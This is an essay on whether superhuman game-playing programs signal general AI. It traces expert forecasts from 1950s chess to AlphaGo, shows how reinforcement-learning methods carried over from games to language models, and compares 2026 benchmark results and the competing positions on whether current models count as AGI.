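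Silver and colleagues' argument has two premises: that only an agent with general abilities could earn a high reward in some environment, and that a learning agent would find a way to earn it. If both are true, the agent will have general abilities. The first premise is false for chess, because a program can win every game without knowing any words and so doesn't need to learn them to earn the reward. Silver and colleagues themselves call Go a simple environment, and say that their examples are far narrower than the world animals live in. Under their theory, then, superhuman play at a board game is no sign of generality, but the same kind of learning might produce generality in a different environment.

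That depends on how rich the environment has to be. Bacteria live on the same planet as people and thrive without language or planning. Silver and colleagues can answer that an organism's body counts as part of its environment, which makes a bacterium's environment much simpler than a person's. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to test. If an agent stays narrow in a complicated world, a supporter can always say that the world wasn't rich enough. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence.

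Roitblat's criticism is too harsh, because the theory usefully predicts that the same algorithm, trained in a series of increasingly varied worlds, should acquire a wider range of abilities. His complaint about evidence is stronger, because Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and natural selection took billions of years.

Environments rich enough to demand general abilities also lack the features that made AlphaZero's training practical. A program can play millions of games of Go because a few simple rules determine everything that happens. A simulator that rewarded persuasion would have to include realistic people, and building those might be as hard as building a general AI. Training in the real world avoids that problem, but it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

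Silver and colleagues doubted that learning from a fixed collection of data would get around this, because they expected it to work only for problems already largely solved in the data. Language models have since become much broader than any game program by learning first from such a collection. The collection was human writing, which covers an enormous range of tasks, and developers didn't have to simulate the people who wrote it.

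## What researchers expected from narrow successes

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted what a champion-level program would mean, often long before one existed. Their predictions are evidence of which tasks experts took as signs of general intelligence, and of how often they misjudged those tasks.

### Early forecasts about chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing an early chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Anicker (2025) quotes the remark in *When machines take over* as typical of its time. The guess was reasonable, because nobody can calculate chess to the end and a strong machine therefore seemed to need something like human judgement.

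In a November 1957 speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon had already made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem that people had posed in the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved much more important results |
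| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, since critics differ |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or statements about programs | Computer models became common, but most theories did not take this form |

Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people do "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of their argument. They called a problem well-structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known, practical method. A problem was ill-structured if it involved words or symbols instead of numbers (as when a manager drafts a sick-leave policy), if its goal was vague, or if no practical method of calculation existed. They believed that programs had begun to solve ill-structured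 problems with rules of thumb, though they warned that there were still very few examples.

Chess is ill-structured mainly in the third way. Its goal is clear and its rules are easy to write down, so mastering it shows little about whether a program can handle vague goals or sick-leave policies. Simon and Newell could have seen from their own distinction that they should not expect too much from a chess-champion program.

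### Lighthill's criticism of game programs

By 1972 the ten years had passed, and chess masters still beat the best programs easily. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, spent two months surveying AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide what research to fund. The council published his survey and several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

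Scientists had written to Lighthill that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought chess was a good way to check such hopes, partly because computer manufacturers had paid for a serious effort, wanting a spectacular win to help sell their machines. After 25 years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Lighthill gave people most of the credit for even that level of play, because programmers had built the evaluation function from human chess knowledge. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer supplied speed and reliability.

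He saw the same pattern elsewhere in AI. Programs for one specialised problem could work well if their designers put in enough detailed knowledge of it, but programs meant to solve problems in general always disappointed. He blamed the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the pieces grows far faster, and soon no computer can search them all.

Lighthill expected the next 25 years to bring more specialised successes but no general-purpose program. That was a good forecast. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won almost exactly 25 years later. But he was too pessimistic about some narrow tasks, such as machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought looked completely out of reach. According to an introduction to the online edition of his report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders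 that lasted almost a decade.

Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, replied that Lighthill had misunderstood what such programs were for. He compared experimental robots to the wind tunnels engineers use to test theories of flight, and thought chess programs were experiments too. On this view, a program that loses to masters can still be worth building if it teaches researchers how problem-solving works.

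### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy of Stanford University, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", agreed with Michie about the purpose of chess research but doubted that the field was pursuing it. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a response to Lighthill, describes a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports the success without explaining how the computer did it. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were people whose thoughts nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and what class of positions would cause the same mistake.

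McCarthy also predicted that master-level chess would take more than better tree search, because a program would have to recognise patterns that correspond to chess ideas, and probably divide a position into parts and combine the results. He had bet £250 on faster progress by 1978, and lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the leading program that year. His prediction about methods was also wrong, since Deep Blue reached champion level mainly through speed.

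Before Deep Blue, McCarthy (1989) had already complained in a draft that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had recently beaten a grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as its opponent.

*AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published a month after Kasparov's defeat, contains the best-known version of this criticism. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

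He listed three human methods that chess programmers had dropped or neglected because computing power made up for them:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did too, but sometimes discarded good moves, so from about 1969 leading programs examined them all.
- People who have rejected a move in one position reject similar moves in similar positions. An early Soviet program could do this, whereas later ones rejected the same moves millions of times.
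- People analyse parts of the board separately, then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide, where he thought people would play almost as well as usual and programs could not search deeply.

McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that a program could win only by using better ideas.

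He expected Go to force researchers back to these methods, and was about half right. AlphaGo's policy network concentrates the search on promising moves, but its designers did not program it to divide the board into parts. He also had a point about incentives, because a chess title is easy to publicise and a tournament rewards any method that wins, even one that is useless for anything else.

### Reactions to Deep Blue and AlphaGo

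Deep Blue's win over Kasparov surprised many computer scientists. After Kasparov won their first match in 1996, Drew McDermott of Yale University told his students that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits the mistake and notes that many people were rushing to explain that the machine wasn't intelligent. One contributor to *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a discussion on the academic mailing list Humanist, called the win a feat of engineering with little bearing on psychology. The contributor was answering a claim that Deep Blue pointed to the future because science and business are full of problems with too many variables to solve in real time.

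Some people then looked to Go. In July 1997 George Johnson reported in *The New York Times* that Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat the best players. Johnson wrote that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016, which surprised even specialists. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, had guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years.

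Computers therefore took four times as long to win at chess as Simon and Newell had predicted, but only about a fifth as long to win at Go as Hut and Coulom had predicted. Knowing a game well, or knowing how to program it, did not make people good at predicting when computers would beat the best human players.

People who were impressed by AlphaGo drew different conclusions from it. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that it was a narrow system that relied on conveniences most real tasks lack, such as a perfect simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had said in January 2016 that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign that general AI might be close. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him after AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017. He argued that computer science had already produced many simple, widely useful tools, and that one more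 was little evidence that general AI needed only a few of them.

Karpathy was right about the finished program. Yudkowsky's case depended on the method being more general than Deep Blue's, and it was. But the much broader systems that followed in later years came mainly from language models trained on human writing, so their arrival doesn't show that a win at Go was good evidence that they were coming.

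### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is people's tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

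Critics sometimes name a test of machine intelligence, then name another once a machine passes it. They may never have intended to accept the result, or they may have learned from it that the test doesn't require general intelligence. In chess, for example, they may have assumed that only a generally intelligent player could win until a narrow program did.

A little probability shows why the second response can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that 10% of advanced programs will be general, that 90% of general programs could win the chess title, and that only 5% of narrow ones could. When a program wins, the chance that it is general should rise from 10% to

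(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If the person then learns that 90% of narrow programs could win too, the same calculation gives 10%, and the title is no evidence of generality. Only the estimate of what a narrow program can do has changed, not the meaning of "intelligent".

Comparing what people wrote before and after Deep Blue can help separate the two readings. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. He had changed his mind about chess after seeing that Deep Blue showed no sign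 of general intelligence. McCarthy had also said in advance which human methods master-level play would need, and programs then reached that level without them.

The learning interpretation fits the history of computer chess better, because chess machines did not bring the general abilities that Newell, Shaw and Simon expected. Dreyfus had warned against this kind of extrapolation long before Deep Blue won.

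But the charge of moving the goalposts is fair against anyone who says a machine isn't intelligent and won't say what would count as intelligence. It is also partly fair against people who replaced chess with Go, since they had just learned that a board game was a poor test and then chose another board game. Learning that chess doesn't require general intelligence is no reason to deny that a chess program has any real ability. McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison to make the opposite point, that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

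### What surveys of AI researchers recorded

Individual quotations may be unrepresentative, so surveys are a better record of what the field believed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked when machines would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. They also asked some respondents when unaided machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could fill every occupation better and more cheaply.

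| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines better at every task | Even chance of machines better in every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's win, the researchers surveyed expected machines to outperform people at translation by 2024, at school essays by 2026, at surgery by 2053 and at everything by 2061. They clearly did not expect success at one task to quickly bring success at the rest. They were also asked when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as a person plays. The typical answer was about 18 years, although AlphaGo had already won with far more practice. The researchers were therefore distinguishing skill at Go from the ability to learn it efficiently.

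The forecast dates deserve little trust. Researchers' forecasts for when machines would do every task better than people and when they could fill every occupation were 69 to 104 years apart, depending on the survey. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Only about a fifth of those invited in 2016 replied, and nobody knows whether the others would have answered differently.

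AlphaZero, AlphaStar and AlphaFold 2 all appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, yet the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year. It moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that one broad system changed researchers' expectations much more than a series of narrow ones did, though the 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, and respondents didn't have to give reasons. All three surveys record past beliefs, and even the 2023 respondents had seen only models that are now several generations old.

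### How professional chess lives with engines

Chess players have had longer than almost any other profession to get used to superior machines. To study how they adapted, the sociologist Anicker analysed about 271 hours of commentary from 11 world championship and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024, along with interviews and online discussions. He searched the 2.2 million words of transcripts for terms such as "engine" and "human", and read the key passages closely.

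In 2013 the commentators worked without an engine, and any viewer with a computer could see when they were wrong. The 2014 championship introduced a compromise that became standard, a bar that shows viewers and commentators which side the engine rates as better and by how much, but not which moves it would play. Commentators still explain the game in human terms, but quickly take back an opinion if the bar moves against it.

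Engines also changed what counts as a good move. Players now talk about the "accuracy" of a game, which measures how closely the moves match an engine's choices. When commentators praise a move that the engine doesn't favour, they often call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that appears 24 times in the transcripts.

Anicker divides the history into four phases:

1. Programs are too weak to be much use.
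2. People who use a program do better than people who don't. Chess reached this phase in the 1980s and 1990s.
3. Programs beat everyone, but a person can still improve a program's analysis. This lasted from 1997 until engines adopted neural networks.
4. Human help no longer improves the result.

He finds clear signs of the fourth phase. A former challenger for the world title said in 2024 that ten years earlier he would have been happy to play against a supercomputer using a laptop and his own knowledge. He was no longer sure he would add anything, even with a supercomputer of his own.

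Anicker also thinks commentators treat engines as agents with opinions, because they use phrases such as "the engine says" 158 times. That is weak evidence, since people also say "the clock says three". "Thinks" and "believes" would be better evidence, but they appear only 17 and 6 times.

Chess engines have created problems for players, who memorise long engine-prepared openings they may not fully understand, then go wrong when an opponent leaves the prepared line. Some players choose slightly worse moves to leave that line sooner. All 12 slow games of the 2018 world championship were draws, and Magnus Carlsen later turned to faster games, where preparation matters less, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*.

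Yet audiences and prize money have grown. Anicker attributes part of this growth to engines, because the evaluation bar immediately shows people who couldn't judge a position that a player has blundered. The engines' contribution is hard to estimate, since online platforms, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also brought people to chess.

He doesn't expect every profession to fare as well. Spectators watch chess because they care about the people playing, and would lose interest if two engines played instead. Patients mainly want a correct diagnosis, so a radiologist who could no longer improve on a program's reading would have no such audience.

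## What broadly capable models show about the link

Nobody has turned a champion-level game program into a general one. Stockfish still plays only chess, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo. The broad models of 2026, which can prove theorems, write software and discuss a diagnosis, started as text predictors. Their developers then improved them with training methods that earlier teams had tried on games.

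### How one model learned many tasks

A large language model first learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(next token | everything before it)

A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it only 0.01.

Predicting the next token is a single narrow objective, but the training data is extremely varied. Continuing "7 × 8 =" requires arithmetic, continuing a French sentence requires grammar, and when continuing a list of chess moves, it helps to keep track of the pieces. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives a chess rating of about 1700, the level of a decent club player, for one of OpenAI's 2023 text models, which played purely by predicting the next move. Many later models also learn from images, which developers cut into patches that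 the network handles much like tokens.

By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate a phrase or do a simple sum after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. But a model that only continues text can respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turned to reinforcement learning to make such models reliably useful.

### From Atari to reasoning models

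PPO, the algorithm behind the *Freeway* agent that did badly on an empty road, has also had a long career in language models:

1. In 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.
2. In 2019 OpenAI Five used a much larger version of it, with self-play, to beat the *Dota 2* champions.
3. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and that prediction became the reward.
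4. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a simpler variant called GRPO.
5. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using GRPO on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. One model's success rate on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits the size of each change. Training raises

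min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better than expected the action turned out, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a successful action had a probability of 10%, the same batch of experience stops pushing it up once it reaches 12%.

PPO normally needs a second network to estimate what to expect. GRPO has the model try each problem several times and compares every attempt with the group:

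Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose one attempt out of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempt more likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

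The algorithm carried over from games to language, but no game program's weights did. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof and earn a reward, much as two random *Generals.io* players rarely captured a base. Learning from human text first gives the model a reasonable chance of succeeding at many tasks, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

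Tree search worked less well for language models. DeepSeek tried a version of AlphaGo's search but abandoned it because text has far more possible continuations than chess, and the team struggled to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. Its models instead learned to try alternatives and check their work within one long written answer.

### AlphaZero's loop in words

AlphaZero's cycle of searching and then learning from the search can work in language when something reliable judges the results. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used it to train Queen, which recommends a chess move and explains it. Queen joins a small general-purpose language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

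1. Queen explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the three positions that those moves lead to. If it recommends a mistake in one of them, the process restarts from that position.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the moves in the merged explanation with those in the first one, and the team discards the merged version if its moves are worse.
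5. Queen trains on the explanations that remain, so that it can produce them without the extra steps.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds. Its gains depended on two narrow systems, the Leela network that reads the board and the Stockfish engine that checks the moves. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version without the Leela network, it lost all 32 of its test games. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) compares that version's rating of 514 with the finished Queen's. The fair comparison is with Queen's rating at the same early stage, 1782, which is still 1268 points higher.

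### How general models play chess

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, which had to rely on their own reasoning. The ratings below use the scale of the chess site Lichess. The Leela network's rating comes from Novaknown.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster) | 2470 |
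| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in 93 games against the Leela network, even with the network playing without search. With search, Leela and Stockfish are much stronger. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. But the gap is far too large for that uncertainty to matter. Google had already said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that dedicated engines would beat every leading general model "without a doubt".

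General models were weak at chess but have improved quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 earlier models and found that none could beat a program that imitates amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

Models that perform similarly in other work can differ greatly at chess. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play one another, 40 games per pair. The models did not get a list of legal moves, and a model that gave four illegal moves in a row lost the game. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came top with a rating of 1325 on the tournament's own scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then among the best models for programming, got 236. Taken literally, that gap means Opus would score one point in about 530 games against Gemini. Chess is therefore a poor measure of breadth, even among broad systems.

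A general model can also make up for its weakness at a game by writing a program to play it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays the original *StarCraft*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs. An hour is very little time for such a project, so this result reflects the model's speed more than what it could eventually build.

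### What broad models could do by late 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest superhuman results. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November came a proof, also produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

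The publicly available model GPT-6 Astra has also contributed to new results on primes. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and later reduced the figure to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped to reduce it to 186. An AI system that solves a problem every mathematician who tried had failed to solve has outperformed the best humans on that problem, but it may still fail at another that a good graduate student could solve.

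AI is roughly level with the best people at forecasting. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. But in a separate comparison, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of the ten best bots, which was a statistical tie.

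General models are much weaker at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Real homes are harder for robots, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 12% on household tasks.

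### Learning an unfamiliar game

The Atari agents of the 2010s and early 2020s failed when a familiar game changed. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's abstract puzzles, is a harder test because every game is new. The games are small, turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World.

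ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with the second kind of software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Astra therefore learned the games in fewer moves than a typical successful player, which is impressive but not superhuman. The full test was also expensive, at about $19,000. But Astra worked out the rules of each new game while playing it, whereas PPO needed millions of frames to learn *Freeway*.

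In a third set-up, Astra could run its own code and wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one to handle combat and another to handle moving patrols. These programs are tiny narrow systems that a broad model built as it needed them.

### Why the profiles are uneven

A model can outdo every mathematician on a problem and still be worse than ordinary people at something they find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 39 of its 100 robot episodes, whereas most adults rarely fail to move their own bodies as they intend, although steering a robot is a different task. Most of the AI models that Kang and colleagues tested on pictures also did no better than people with unlimited viewing time.

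Raw benchmark scores can exaggerate or hide this unevenness. OpenAI lists Astra at 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. It gives no human scores for either, so the gap could just mean that AutomationBench is the harder test. Comparisons between models avoid this problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra ahead of all other models in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

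The way developers train these models probably explains much of the pattern. Mathematics has a huge written record, and a program can check many of the answers. Controlling a robot's arm has neither advantage, since people seldom write down how they move and practice with a real robot is slow. Chess has both, yet general models play it only moderately well, probably because few developers have made it a priority. If this is right, broad models are strongest where the conditions behind earlier narrow successes hold (clear rewards and fast practice) and developers have used them.

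### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind is meant to measure uneven profiles properly. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

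Researchers would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party had checked. They would then compare its results on each faculty with those of a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, and its profile would show both numbers instead of an average.

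Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the median on all ten faculties as a sign that a system would do well in many real situations. Most people would fall short of that standard on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. At the top end, the framework is less demanding than a match against a champion, since someone who beats 99% of ordinary adults at reasoning may be far from the best in the world.

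The framework tests a whole system, including any built-in tools. This makes sense for predicting what a product can do, but it means a model that calls Stockfish would count as superhuman at chess. The profiles published with the framework describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### The case that general AI is already here

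In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. In an article for the university, Johnson explains that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence in each. They don't require perfection, a human-like design or mastery of every task, because no person has all of these. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

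Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert work, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They think models have reached the first two, and that demanding the third would disqualify almost everybody. When critics object that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. When critics object that models lack bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking.

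The *Nature* article's best argument is its comparison with individuals. A person who can't play chess or speak French is still generally intelligent, so a model with a few odd gaps can be too. But someone who can't speak French can learn it and still know it next year, and being unable to learn and retain new skills would be a more serious gap than not knowing French. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also objects that the *Nature* article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. A reader could accept that models are intelligent across many fields and still deny that they match people at most tasks, which is what AGI usually means.

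### The case that important gaps remain

Others accept the achievements but think something essential is missing. In *A Definition of AGI*, that is mainly memory. According to Aguilera Briones, the paper found models strong in knowledge but severely deficient at storing new long-term memories. Margondai and colleagues think humans have lasting advantages in learning from little data, handling new problems, knowing when they are wrong, staying reliable over long tasks and acting in the physical world.

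Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite 2025 scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of new abstract puzzles, but OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%. Their point about data has held up better. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and they say language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Models can also lose old skills when developers train them on new ones, as happened with the networks that learned one Atari game after another.

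Reliability is easy to overlook because headline figures often give the length of task that a model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues cite Toby Ord's suggestion that success decays steadily as tasks get longer. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

where h is the length that the model completes half the time. Suppose h is eight hours. The model would complete 80% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, but to complete 99% it would have to stick to tasks of about seven minutes. An employer who needs work done right nearly every time would therefore see a much less capable system than the headline suggests. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so the formula is only a guide.

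ARC Prize also declines to call Astra AGI, even though the model almost completed its ARC-AGI-3 test. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to Astra's result. However, a critic who finds each new test insufficient should say what result would be enough.

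### The case against generality as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, say both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. They think people aren't general either. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people don't notice the tasks they can't do. On this view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and he is bad at it too compared with a computer.

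Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true of any physical system, but a person can still handle a much wider range of problems than Stockfish can.

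They propose a different goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Such a system could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, because the list of possible skills is endless. This is a useful measure, close to Chollet's. But a system that could learn to beat people at everything would be extremely general in the ordinary sense of having a wide range, so part of the disagreement is about what "general" means.

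Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialised systems will outperform general ones has a mixed record. It holds in chess. In mathematics, the specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and days of computing. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the human time limit. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad model could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts inside. That may well happen, but allowing for it makes their prediction hard to test.

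They also doubt that language models can go much further, because errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is less than one in 20,000. The long proofs that models wrote in 2026 are good evidence against applying this formula directly, since a model can go back and correct a mistake.

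### What evidence divides the three positions

Whether current models count as AGI depends largely on the definition. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a broad cognitive profile or efficient learning, and the evidence was insufficient to determine whether models could replace workers across the economy.

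The newer evidence on learning is harder to dismiss. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support Chen and colleagues, because the model learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. The results also favour a broad language model by the measure Goldfeder and colleagues prefer. But each game is short, and the model's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes. A better test would give a model and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job for several months, without letting developers retrain the model for it. If the model kept improving, remembered what it had learned and made no more serious mistakes than the employees, the case based on gaps in learning and reliability would become very weak. If it had to relearn the job each day, Chen and colleagues would have to explain why that doesn't matter.
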